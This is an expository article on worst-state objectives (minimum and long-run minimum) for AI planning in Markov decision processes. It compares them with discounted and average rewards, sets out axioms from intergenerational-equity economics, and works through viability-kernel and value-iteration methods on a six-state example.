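# Objectives that judge an unending future by its worst state, and how they make AI planners behave

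## What does it mean to judge a future by its worst state?

A planning agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, chooses between courses of action by comparing the futures they lead to, using a rule that gives each future a single score. In artificial intelligence, the rule usually adds up how good each moment is or takes the average over time. A worst-state objective scores a future by its lowest point instead, so a future in which every day but one is excellent scores no higher than its one bad day. Such objectives suit problems in which the whole is only as good as its weakest part. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, call these weakest-link problems and give the example of network routing, where the aim is to find a path whose narrowest link is as wide as possible.

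Unlike a path through a network, an unending future can contain bad moments that keep recurring forever, as well as ones that happen only once. Worst-state objectives therefore come in two versions. The *minimum objective* ranks futures by the lowest point they reach at any time, while the *long-run minimum objective* ranks them by the lowest point that recurs forever.

### States, actions and streams

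Both versions rest on a model of the world from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions give good results. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe it as a loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the agent observes the current *state* of the world and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number that measures how good the step was. Chance can affect the outcome, so the same action in the same state may lead to different new states. If the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, the model is a *Markov decision process*.

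*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a small example with only a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start state, one action leads to the good state with probability p and to the bad state with probability 1 − p, and the other action swaps these probabilities. The good and bad states both lead back to the start state, whatever the agent does. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the other two.

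A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can depend on everything that has happened so far and can involve chance. The simplest policies depend only on the current state and always give the same action for that state.

The *score* of a state s, written r(s), is a number that measures how good that state is. (The literature mostly calls scores rewards or payoffs, and often attaches them to moves between states instead of to states. Mayr and Munday (2022) point out in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* that one can easily translate either form into the other.) An agent that acts forever passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and produces an endless sequence of scores r₀, r₁, r₂, …, called the *stream*, where rₜ is short for r(sₜ). In Grand-Clément's example with p = 1, an agent that always takes the first action gets the stream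 0, 1, 0, 1, …. When nothing is left to chance, a policy and a starting state yield exactly one stream, so comparing plans means comparing streams.

### Four ways to value a stream

The most common rule is the *discounted sum*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Each step counts less than the one before, which keeps the endless sum finite as long as the scores are bounded. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret γ as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ gives a *discounted average*, which is on the same scale as the scores and ranks plans in the same order as the sum. With γ = 0.9, the score at step t has weight 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ, and the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight.

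The *long-run average* weights all steps equally. It is the limit of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t as t grows. For some streams this running average never converges, so *Quantitative Language Automata* (Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues, 2025) lists a lower and an upper version. The two are equal for every stream considered below.

Under the minimum objective, the value of a stream is inf rₜ over all t ≥ 0, where inf stands for infimum, the greatest number that no score falls below. If only finitely many different scores can occur, the infimum is the lowest score in the stream. Otherwise a stream may approach its infimum without reaching it, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … approaches 0.

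The long-run minimum objective uses the limit inferior, or liminf. To compute it, delete the first n scores, take the infimum of what remains, and let n grow without end:

lim inf rₜ = lim (n → ∞) of inf { rₜ : t ≥ n }

*Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2008) also describes the liminf as the greatest value v such that, from some time on, the scores are always at least v. When there are finitely many different scores, *Expressiveness and Closure Properties for Quantitative Languages* (2010) describes it more simply as the smallest number that appears infinitely often. This simpler description does not work with infinitely many different scores. In Mayr and Munday's example, the stream −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, …, every score is negative and no score appears twice, but the liminf is 0 and the infimum is −1/2.

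Four streams are enough to pull these rules apart.

| Stream | Scores | Minimum | Long-run minimum | Long-run average | Discounted average (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 forever | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 once, then 9 forever | 2 | 9 | 9 | 8.3 |
| D | 9 for 100 steps, then 3 forever | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9.0 |
| E | 5, 9, 5, 9, and so on | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6.9 |

The four objectives give four different rankings. The minimum ranks A and E joint first, then D, then B. The long-run minimum ranks B first, then A and E tied, then D. The long-run average gives the order B, E, A, D, and the discounted average gives D, B, E, A.

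The disagreements over B and D have different causes. B's only poor step is its first, which sets its score under the minimum objective but has no effect on the long-run minimum or the long-run average. Those two rules are *prefix-independent*, meaning that changing any finite opening part of the stream leaves the value unchanged. B would still score 9 on both if it opened with a million 2s. D has a hundred good steps followed by an endless run of 3s. With γ = 0.9, all the steps after the hundredth together carry a weight of about 0.00003, so the 3s lower the discounted average by less than a thousandth of a point. That result depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.99, D drops to 6.8, behind B and E. At 0.999, it drops to about 3.6, in last place, and the discounted ranking matches the ranking by long-run average. This is expected, since Kaelbling and colleagues describe the average as the limiting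 case of discounting as γ approaches 1.

Stream E is never worse than stream A and is better at every second step, yet both worst-state objectives give them the same value. Whether that is a defect depends on which axioms about time one accepts. A soft minimum, which is a smooth average that gives low scores much more weight than high ones, would rank E above A.

The choice of rule matters even for ordinary objectives. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small world in which the agent makes one real decision, between three paths, at the start. The first path has the highest total reward over the next five steps (6, against 0 for each of the others). The second has the highest discounted sum with γ = 0.9 (59.0, against 16.2 for the first and 58.5 for the third). The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. They advise choosing the criterion carefully in any application.

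The two worst-state objectives are easy to understand when acceptable states score 1 and unacceptable states score 0. The minimum is then 1 exactly when the agent never visits an unacceptable state, which is the ordinary engineering notion of safety. The long-run minimum is 1 exactly when the agent visits unacceptable states only finitely many times. Researchers in software verification call this condition a coBüchi objective. With more than two scores, a worst-state objective grades plans by the lowest score they allow, either at all times or from some time on.

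### Three targets when chance is at work

When chance affects what happens, a policy can produce many possible streams, each with its own probability and its own lowest score. Evaluating the policy then requires both valuing each stream and combining those values. The framework of Henzinger and colleagues uses separate functions for these steps. One function values a single endless stream, and others combine the values of many streams, for instance by taking the lowest or the expected value. There are three natural targets for the minimum objective.

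The *expected minimum*, E[inf rₜ], is the average, over chance, of the lowest score in the stream. An agent may instead fix a level c and maximise the probability that the score never falls below it, Pr[inf rₜ ≥ c]. Or it may choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. Suppose three plans, X, Y and Z, lead to the following lowest scores, and c is 4.

| Plan | Lowest score in the stream | Expected minimum | Probability of never falling below 4 | Worst possible outcome |
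|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 for certain | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 4 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Z | 9 or 1, with equal probability | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each target selects a different plan. Z has the best expected minimum, Y the best chance of staying at or above 4, and X the best worst outcome. So an agent that judges each future by its worst state need not be cautious about which future it gets. The expected minimum is risk-neutral across futures, so a good chance of a high floor can outweigh an even chance of a low one. Mayr and Munday make the same observation about the long-run minimum. A policy that maximises the expected liminf may accept a high probability of a negative liminf if the remaining runs have a huge positive one. Maximising the probability of a non-negative liminf gives no reason to make that trade. However, the threshold target treats falling just short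 of c the same as falling far short of it.

Chatterjee and Henzinger define the value of a Markov decision process as the highest expected path value that any policy can achieve. This definition values each path before averaging, and the order matters. Mayr and Munday describe a process with two equally likely runs, one with the scores 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the other with 1, 0, 1, 0, …. They use it for the highest recurring score, but it also works for the lowest. The expected score at every step is 1/2, so the minimum of the expected scores is 1/2. But each run keeps returning to 0, so the expected minimum is 0. Averaging first hides low scores that occur at different times in different runs.

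The third target has a long history in research on safe learning, usually with a total in place of a minimum. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, retell a 1994 example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected discounted return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ. In the worst case, the first returns only 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximizes expected return chooses the first policy, while one that maximizes the worst-case return gives up one point of expected return to raise its guarantee by 266. The worst-case criterion doesn't use probabilities, so the bad case counts the same whether it is common or, as García and Fernández put it, highly unlikely. Because the criterion applies to the *total*, a policy can have an excellent guarantee and still pass through a very bad moment, just as stream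 B beats stream A on the discounted average despite its opening 2.

### Worst moment, worst-off person, worst model

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst part is best, so the result depends on what counts as a part. The political philosopher John Rawls made the idea famous in the early 1970s by treating persons as the parts, so that resources should go to the person who is least well off. He asked readers to judge possible societies from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which place in them they would fill. The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1975 in favour of maximising expected utility, which comes close to maximising the sum over persons. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, tested ordinary people's intuitions. Participants played a hotel manager who must serve one drink to two guests with different tastes. In one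 choice, the guests' combined enjoyment of the four drinks was 7, 13, 15 and 14, and the less happy guest's enjoyment was 3, 5, 4 and 2, so the sum favours the third drink and maximin the second. Over twenty such choices, maximin best described 83 per cent of the 36 participants in the basic version. Among 33 others, who were asked to imagine being one of the guests without knowing which, the share was 48 per cent. That seems to count against Rawls's argument, though the groups were small and the researchers found no significant difference between the conditions overall.

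In a follow-up by Gates and colleagues, participants served the same two guests two drinks in a row. Maximin on each guest's *total* enjoyment best described 87 per cent of participants, whereas maximin within a single round best described 58 per cent for the first drink and 46 per cent for the second. Many participants were willing to give a guest a poor drink if the other round made up for it. They summed each guest's enjoyment over time, then took the minimum over guests. A worst-state objective takes its minimum over time, so nothing in a later round can make up for a poor drink.

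The parts can also be candidate descriptions of the world. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the robust value of a policy as its expected return under whichever member of that set is worst for it. Similarly, an agent that is unsure about its scores can keep several candidate utility functions and choose the plan whose lowest value among them is highest. In both cases, each value being compared is normally still a discounted sum over time.

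Grand-Clément's three-state example shows how much planning for the worst model can differ from planning for the worst moment. Suppose p can be anything from 0 to 1 and the agent uses a fixed rule in the start state: it takes the first action with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. It then reaches the good state with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) in each round. The least favourable p makes this the smaller of q and 1 − q. Always taking the same action therefore guarantees nothing, while tossing a fair coin guarantees the good state half the time, so an agent that plans for the worst model has a reason to toss the coin. For an agent that plans for the worst moment, every policy is worth exactly 0, because the world keeps returning to a start state that scores 0.

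## What do these objectives ignore, and what argues for them anyway?

Under the minimum objective, two streams x and y tie whenever they have the same lowest score (inf xₜ = inf yₜ), whatever else they contain. An agent with this objective has no reason to prefer 5, 9, 9, 9, … to 5, 5, 5, 5, …, although the first stream is better at every step after the first. Under the long-run minimum, x and y tie whenever lim inf xₜ = lim inf yₜ. This objective is prefix-independent, so streams that differ at only finitely many steps always tie.

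The objectives also ignore how often the lowest score occurs. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) compares a stream that repeats a block of ninety-nine 1s and one 0 with a stream that repeats one 1 and ninety-nine 0s. Both worst-state objectives assign both streams a value of 0.

Much of the theory of these rules comes from economists, who use them to compare ways of sharing well-being among an endless series of generations. One generation in their models corresponds to one time step here. Chichilnisky (1997) notes in *What Is Sustainable Development* that the same framework covers agents who live forever and compare paths for their own futures.

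### Which improvements count for nothing

The usual test of a rule's sensitivity is the Pareto principle, under which a change that makes some moments better and none worse must count as an improvement. Economists distinguish several versions of the principle, of differing strength.

| Principle | Requirement | Minimum and long-run minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If no moment is worse, the stream is not worse | Both satisfy it |
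| Weak Pareto | If every moment is better, the stream is better | Both satisfy it when there are finitely many scores, but not in general |
| Intermediate Pareto | If infinitely many moments are better and none is worse, the stream is better | Both fail: 5, 9, 5, 9, … ties with 5, 5, 5, 5, … |
| Strong Pareto | If even one moment is better and none is worse, the stream is better | Both fail: 5, 9, 5, 5, 5, … ties with 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, … |

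Worst-state objectives can violate weak Pareto only when scores take infinitely many different values. Lauwers gives the example of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, which is better at every step than 0, 0, 0, … but has the same infimum and limit inferior. If the world has finitely many states, the better stream reaches its lowest score at some step, and the other stream is lower at that step. A similar argument covers the lowest score that recurs forever. In such a world, an agent with a worst-state objective therefore always prefers an improvement that reaches every moment and never prefers a change that only makes things worse. But it has no reason to seek most improvements that reach only some moments.

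Because the long-run minimum is prefix-independent, its strict preferences are open to objection as well as its ties. It ranks a billion steps at 0 followed by 5.01 forever above 5 forever. Any permanent rise in the lowest recurring score, however small, outweighs any finite loss, however long and deep. An observer also can't check the value, because even a thousand years of watching the agent reveals only an opening part of the stream, which has no bearing on it. The minimum objective is slightly easier to check, because one bad step shows that the value is no higher than that step's score.

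### Equal treatment of all times

The oldest argument for rules of this kind is that the date of an event should not affect its importance. Lauwers quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick: "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Discounting violates this principle. In figures that Lauwers takes from Fleurbaey and Zuber, a dollar invested now must return about 16 dollars after 200 periods at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and about 206 at 2.7 per cent.

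Lauwers illustrates the consequences with a forest. A society can live at a level of 0.1 for n generations while the forest grows, fell it over the next n generations while living at a level of 1, and then live at 0 forever. Or it can cut only what regrows, so that every generation lives at 0.25. The best plan of the first kind has a discounted average of up to 0.3025, so a discounting planner fells the forest. A more patient planner still fells it, but later: with a discount factor of 0.999, the best plan waits about 800 generations before felling starts. Both worst-state objectives value every felling plan at 0 and the sustainable plan at 0.25. But the long-run average gives the same two values, so the example is a stronger argument against discounting than for judging a future by its worst state.

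Lauwers distinguishes two degrees of equal treatment. *Finite anonymity* requires that the value stay the same after any finite number of swaps between the scores of two moments. The long-run average passes this test. *Strong anonymity* requires that the value stay the same after any rearrangement of the stream, including those that move infinitely many scores. Both worst-state objectives pass this test, but the average fails it. The stream with 99 per cent 1s and the stream with 1 per cent 1s each contain infinitely many of both numbers, so one can be rearranged into the other even though their averages differ.

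Any rule that satisfies strong anonymity, which treats all rearrangements of a stream alike, must break strong Pareto. For example, the stream 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … at the first step and the same everywhere else, so strong Pareto requires ranking it higher. But it is also a rearrangement of the other stream, so strong anonymity requires ranking the two equal. Lauwers (2010), in *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility*, shows that the same conflict arises for any rearrangement that cannot be split into separate shuffles of finite groups of steps. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that even finite anonymity is incompatible with strong Pareto if the rule must give each stream a number.

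This partly weakens the Pareto objection, because every numerical rule that treats times equally must disregard some improvements. But equal treatment alone does not require judging a stream by its worst state, or ranking 5, 9, 5, 9, … level with 5 forever. A rule that took the midpoint between the lowest and the highest recurring score would also satisfy strong anonymity, and it would value those streams at 7 and 5.

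### Scores with an order but no size

A second argument starts from the fact that we may know one state is worse than another without knowing by how much. Chambers (2009), in *Intergenerational equity*, proved that three conditions on a numerical rule leave exactly four candidates: the infimum, the limit inferior, and their mirror images, the supremum (the highest score, or the least number that no score exceeds) and the limit superior (with finitely many scores, the highest one that recurs forever). Alcantud and García-Sanz (2009), in *A comment on "Intergenerational equity"*, call the conditions ordinal covariance, monotonicity and reinforcement.

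*Ordinal covariance* means that relabelling the scores without changing their order must relabel the value in the same way. Take these two streams:

- P: 4, 4, 4, 4, …
- Q: 1, 9, 1, 9, …

Q has the higher long-run average, 5 against 4. Now relabel 9 as 6, which leaves the order of the scores as it was. Q's average drops to 3.5 and P comes out ahead. The average therefore depends on how far apart the labels are, and so does any discounted sum. The minimum is 4 for P and 1 for Q both before and after. (For streams that approach their infimum without reaching it, the relabelling also has to be continuous, that is, free of jumps.)

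Under this condition, a stream with finitely many different scores must have one of those scores as its value, which rules out every kind of blending. Suppose a rule assigns the value 5 to Q, whose only scores are 1 and 9. Some relabelling keeps 1 and 9 fixed but moves 5 to 6. Q has not changed, so its value must still be 5, yet the condition requires the value to move to 6. The rule can avoid this contradiction only by valuing Q at 1 or 9.

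*Monotonicity* is the principle from the table above, and it is weak in that it allows ties:

- 5, 5, 5, 5, …
- 5, 9, 5, 9, …

The second stream must not rank below the first. Sums and averages meet this requirement. A rule that rewarded steadiness by subtracting the gap between the highest and lowest scores from the average would violate it, because it would value the second stream at 7 − 4 = 3.

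*Reinforcement* is the condition on joining streams. An endless stream has no last step to which another could be attached, so joining has to mean merging, for instance by taking steps from each in turn. If two streams have the same value, the merged stream must keep it:

- 2, 8, 2, 8, … and 2, 3, 2, 3, … both have a minimum of 2.
- Merged, they give 2, 2, 8, 3, 2, 2, 8, 3, …, again with a minimum of 2.

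The long-run average satisfies this when it exists, but the discounted average does not. With a discount factor of 0.5, the streams 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … are both worth 0.5. Alternating steps from the two streams gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is worth about 0.58, because merging delays some scores more than others.

Reinforcement also rules out the long-run median, an obvious compromise that satisfies the other two conditions. Suppose the median of a stream of 0s and 1s counts as 0 if the running share of 0s keeps returning to one half, and as 1 if the share stays clearly below that. In two such streams, the share can swing slowly between 20 and 50 per cent, peaking in one when it is lowest in the other. Each stream then has a median of 0. When the two are merged, the swings largely cancel, so the share of 0s stays clearly below one half and the median becomes 1.

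Chambers's theorem is a strong argument against summing scores when only their order is meaningful. It does not justify caution, because the same three conditions also allow an agent to judge the future by its *best* moment. Choosing between the four rules requires a further premise, and Alcantud and García-Sanz show that one suitable additional axiom is enough to single out each rule.

Hammond equity, a condition that Lauwers discusses, illustrates what such a premise involves. It holds that raising a low score and lowering a high one, without reversing their order, never makes a stream worse. The supremum violates this condition, because when 9, 0, 0, 0, … becomes 5, 4, 0, 0, …, the highest score falls from 9 to 5. The infimum and the limit inferior satisfy it. The limit superior does too, but only because changing two moments never affects it. To exclude the limit superior, the condition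 would have to cover changes to infinitely many moments at once. Hammond equity is also demanding, since it counts a change from 9 and 0 to 0.2 and 0.1 as no loss. Someone who accepts that has already given the worse moment near-total priority, which is most of what an argument for the minimum objective was supposed to establish.

### Dictatorship of the present and of the future

Chichilnisky objects that each of the standard rules lets one part of time settle every comparison. *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky, 1996) defines two forms of this. A rule is a *dictatorship of the present* if, whenever it ranks stream x above stream y, there is some step after which replacing the rest of both streams with anything would leave the ranking unchanged. It is a *dictatorship of the future* if replacing the opening parts of both streams with anything would leave the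 ranking unchanged. *Intergenerational Choice* (Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky, 1999) restates the second definition more simply as preferences that survive any finite change.

The discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present when scores are bounded. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and x leads y by 0.01 on the discounted average. The steps from the 52nd on have a combined weight of less than 0.005, so changing them in both streams shifts the difference by less than 0.01, and x stays ahead. Chichilnisky says that at a 5 per cent discount rate the earth's whole output 200 years from now is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, about the price of an apartment. That figure looks too low. Discounting at 5 per cent for 200 years divides a sum by about 17,000, which would leave well over a billion dollars of the roughly 30 trillion that the world produced annually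 in the mid-1990s. A few hundred thousand dollars fits a rate closer to 10 per cent. Even the corrected figure is a strange limit on what to spend to prevent the destruction of the earth.

Chichilnisky and Lauwers both note that the long-run minimum is a dictatorship of the future. So is the long-run average, and both results follow from prefix-independence. Discounting is a dictatorship of the present, but the two kinds of dictatorship are less alike than their names suggest. Under discounting, every step has some weight, strong Pareto holds, and a discount factor near 1 greatly delays the point after which later steps can't change the ranking. At 0.999, the same lead of 0.01 can be overturned until about 5,300 steps have passed. Under the long-run minimum, the early steps have no weight, and no parameter can give them any.

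The minimum objective is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. It ranks 5 forever above 3 forever, but changing a single 5 to 0 reverses that ranking, whether the change comes at the first step or the billionth. Chichilnisky rejects it for a different reason: she requires a rule to rank a stream higher whenever one generation gains and none loses. Her proposal, which adds a term for the long run to a discounted sum, meets that requirement and avoids both dictatorships.

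In one respect, the worst-state objectives do better than the rules that Chichilnisky prefers. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky ask whether a rule can take every endless subset of times or scenarios into account. In their example, odd-numbered generations live after a huge meteorite strike and even-numbered generations live without one. A rule could avoid both dictatorships and still disregard the long-run fate of every odd-numbered generation. They prove that no rule given by a smooth function can protect all such subsets, because there are too many for each to get a positive share of the weight. The minimum and the long-run minimum are not smooth and do not work by sharing out weight. Both fall if the scores in any endless subset fall far enough and stay there, though raising the scores in that subset may change neither.

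### Can many small gains outweigh one bad moment?

Li and Wakker (2024) make the rival case for averages in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*. They consider streams that repeat a finite block forever, on which the minimum and the long-run minimum coincide. They prove that a ranking of these streams satisfies four conditions exactly when it follows the average of some utility assigned to each outcome. The minimum also satisfies two of the conditions: the ranking is complete and consistent, and reordering the block makes no difference. The disagreement is over the other two, which the minimum violates.

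The first of these is independence, which requires that changing a score two streams share not affect how they compare. The minimum violates this. Under it, the repeating blocks 0, 5 and 0, 9 tie, but replacing the shared 0 with a 9 puts the second ahead. This violation can be defended, because how much a gain matters can reasonably depend on the other scores in the stream. Lauwers retells an example by the economist Geir Asheim in which someone prefers 0, 0.75, 1, 1, 1, … to 0.25, 0.25, 1, 1, 1, …. If every later 1 becomes 0.25, that person might well change their mind, since the 0.75 originally went to one of the worse-off generations and now goes to the best-off one.

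The remaining condition is harder to give up. Li and Wakker's Archimedean axiom requires that enough repetitions of an advantage make up for any one disadvantage. Suppose one stream is made of blocks of n 9s followed by a 0, and another of blocks of n 5s followed by a 1. The first stream has the higher average from n = 1 on, and as n grows it is better at nearly every step. The minimum still ranks the second stream higher for every n, because its worst state is 1 rather than 0. In this sense, worst-state objectives ignore nearly everything that happens. Appealing to equal treatment doesn't answer this objection, because the average also treats the steps within a block equally.

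The objection that a change from 5 to 9 is large and a change from 1 to 0 is small assumes that the sizes of these changes mean something. They do when the scores measure money or hours of operation, so in those cases the objection stands and the ordinal argument for the minimum doesn't apply. When the scores only rank states from worse to better, the changes have no sizes to compare, though one can still object that a billion improved time steps count for nothing against one that is worse.

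This defence covers even fewer objectives when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier comparison of plans, one plan's lowest score was equally likely to be 9 or 1, so its expected minimum was 5 and it beat a certain 3. If the 9 is relabelled as 4, which keeps the order of the scores, the expected minimum drops to 2.5 and the plan loses. Maximising the expected minimum therefore requires scores whose sizes are meaningful, so ignoring those sizes within a single stream cannot be justified by saying that they have no meaning. The defence still works for maximising the probability of staying at or above a fixed level and for choosing the plan with the best worst outcome, because both use only the order of the scores.

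## How does a planner find the best worst state when it knows the rules of its world?

Written-out streams are easy to compare, but even a small world can have infinitely many of them if the same choice keeps coming up. A planner that knows every state's score and where every action leads can work with the states instead. An example world with six states and no randomness shows how.

| State | Score | Possible next states |
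|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | A, B or C |
| A | 4 | G |
| B | 5 | B (repeats forever) |
| C | 8 | D |
| D | 3 | C |
| G | 9 | G (repeats forever) |

The agent makes its only real choice at Start. Going to A produces the stream 6, 4, 9, 9, …, B produces 6, 5, 5, 5, …, and C produces 6, 8, 3, 8, 3, …. Under the minimum objective, the agent goes to B, because the lowest score on that route is 5, against 4 through A and 3 through C. Under the long-run minimum, it goes through A to G, where the lowest recurring score is 9. The route to G also ranks first under the long-run average, but unlike the long-run minimum, the average ranks the loop between C and D (5.5) above B (5).

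### The threshold method

To find the best minimum, a planner can ask whether the agent is able to keep its score at or above some level c forever, and then raise c until the answer is no:

1. Fix a level c.
2. Delete every state that scores below c.
3. Delete every state that has no action leading to a remaining state.
4. Repeat step 3 until a round deletes nothing.
5. Raise c and start again.

At level 6, step 2 deletes A, B and D. C scores 8, but it leads only to D, so the first round of step 3 deletes it. Start has now lost all three of its exits, so the next round deletes it too. One round is not enough because, as *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out, a system can be able to avoid failing immediately but still be certain to fail later.

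| Level | Deleted for a low score | Deleted for lack of an exit | Remaining states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none | all six |
| 4 | D | C | Start, A, B, G |
| 5 | A, D | C | Start, B, G |
| 6 | A, B, D | C, then Start | G |
| 8 | Start, A, B, D | C | G |
| 9 | Start, A, B, C, D | none | G |

Start survives at level 5 but not at level 6, so its best minimum is 5. Its only remaining exit at level 5 is B, so the planner should choose B.

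The states that remain at a given level form the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some plan keeps the score at or above that level forever. Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009) explain in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* why the procedure finds exactly this set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can stay at or above the level for the next k steps. When a round deletes nothing, every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state, so the agent can continue forever. The procedure never deletes a state on an endless path that stays at or above the level, because the agent can always move to the next state on that path.

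An agent in the kernel can still make an unsafe choice. Bonneuil and Boucekkine (2009), in *Sustainability, Optimality, and Viability in the Ramsey model*, note that from any state inside the kernel at least one path never falls below the threshold, while every path from outside eventually does. Start is in the kernel at level 5, but an agent that moves to C will still meet a 3.

Doyen and Martinet (2012), in *Maximin, viability and sustainability*, show that viability kernels yield the economists' maximin value, which is the highest level of well-being that an economy can sustain for every generation. They also show that the maximin path is one of the viable paths. An earlier version of the paper (Martinet and Doyen, 2010) describes the final step as a static optimisation problem. Once the planner has the kernels, it only has to find the largest level c whose kernel contains the starting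 state.

The kernels also cover plans that fall short of the maximin value. At level 4, both A and B are acceptable exits from Start, so a planner that needs a floor of only 4 can go to G and collect 9s. Gajardo and Doyen extend the approach to several criteria, such as an economic and an ecological standard that cannot substitute for each other. The kernels then show how far the planner can raise one standard before it has to lower the other.

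### How much work the method takes

In a finite world, the planner only needs to try levels equal to scores that occur in it. For a single level, *The complexity of mean payoff games using universal graphs* (2018) gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of possible moves, even if an opponent makes some of them. Because the kernel can only shrink as the level rises, the planner can start from the previous kernel each time it raises the level, instead of from all the states.

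Sometimes one round of deletion is enough. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues model a fishery off Peru with two stocks, anchovy and hake, and require a minimum biomass and a minimum catch for each. They assume that neither stock shrinks when both are at their minimum biomass and the fleets take only the minimum catch. From any state that survives the first round, the fleets can fish both stocks down to exactly the minimum and hold them there, so a second round would delete nothing. This plan fully meets the method's standard, which does not reward leaving more fish than the minimum.

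Fish stocks, positions and speeds vary continuously, and a computer usually has to approximate them with a grid of points. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the standard algorithm, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre, as approaching the kernel from outside. Its result generally includes some states outside the kernel, though fewer as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a kernel computed on a grid can leave out safe states or include unsafe ones. A guarantee that holds on the grid may therefore fail in the real system.

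Grids also grow very quickly with the number of quantities they track. Bonneuil and Boucekkine put the practical limit of Saint-Pierre's algorithm at three quantities. *Robust Invariant Sets Computation for Switched Discrete-Time Polynomial Systems* (Xue and Zhan, 2018) includes an example with seven, where a grid with 20 points per quantity would have 1.28 billion points. The paper gives no running time for the grid method on this example. An alternative method, which searches for a polynomial that marks out a safe set, took about four minutes. The sets it finds are safe, but they can be much smaller than the largest safe set.

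### One equation for every level

The planner can also handle all the levels at once. The best minimum from a state s, V(s), is the lower of the state's own score and the best minimum available from the next state.

V(s) = min( r(s), highest V(s′) among the possible next states s′ )

This worst-state equation is the counterpart of the Bellman equation, which computes a discounted sum by adding the state's score to γ times the best value of the next state. To solve the worst-state equation, the planner starts with V equal to r in every state, computes the right-hand side for each state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats.

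| | Start | A | B | C | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = r | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| After one round | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| After three rounds | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Start keeps its value of 6 in the first round because C still appears worth 8. Once C has dropped to 3, the best value among Start's next states is B's 5. After n rounds, V(s) is the best minimum the agent can achieve over s and the next n states. The states with V at or above c are exactly those that survive n rounds of deletion at level c.

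The choice of starting values matters because the equation has many solutions. B has score 5 and repeats forever, so its equation is V(B) = min(5, V(B)), which holds for any V(B) up to 5. Some wrong solutions lead to wrong decisions. If V(B) is 2 and the other loops have their correct values, the best next value from Start is A's 4, so V(Start) is 4 and every equation holds. A planner that uses this solution goes to A and gets a minimum of 4 instead of 5. Starting the procedure from V = 0 everywhere also fails, because min(r(s), 0) is 0 for every state in this world, so the values never change.

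Iterating downward from V = r avoids the wrong solutions because the true value is the largest solution. Given any solution, the agent can always move to the next state with the highest V. By the equation, V never falls along this path, and no state scores less than its own V. The agent can therefore guarantee that it never meets a score below the V of its starting state, so no solution can exceed the true value.

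The starting values V = r are at least as high as the true values, because no minimum can exceed the current score. Updating never takes them below the true values, since raising the values of the next states never lowers the result. In a finite world, the values can fall only finitely many times. When they stop falling, they form a solution at least as high as the true values, and the true values are the only such solution.

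Xue and Zhan, who work with the largest constraint violation instead of the lowest score, warn about iterating without this precaution. Their procedure can start from any bounded function, but without discounting it may not converge, or may converge to a wrong solution. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) relies on the downward principle in continuous control problems. If the initial guess counts too many states as safe, the standard iteration converges to the viability kernel of the guessed set.

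Another remedy is to fix the values of the loops in advance. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) does this for tasks written in temporal logic, where failing loops that the agent can never leave must have the value zero. In the six-state world, setting V to 5 for B, 9 for G and 3 for C and D determines the values of the remaining states. Discounting the recursion also leaves only one solution, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains, but discounting changes the objective.

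### When chance affects the next state

Suppose A leads to G with probability p and otherwise to D. A planner that wants the best worst outcome can still use the threshold method, but it now keeps a state only if some action there leads *only* to states it also keeps. At level 4, the planner therefore deletes A, however small the chance of reaching D.

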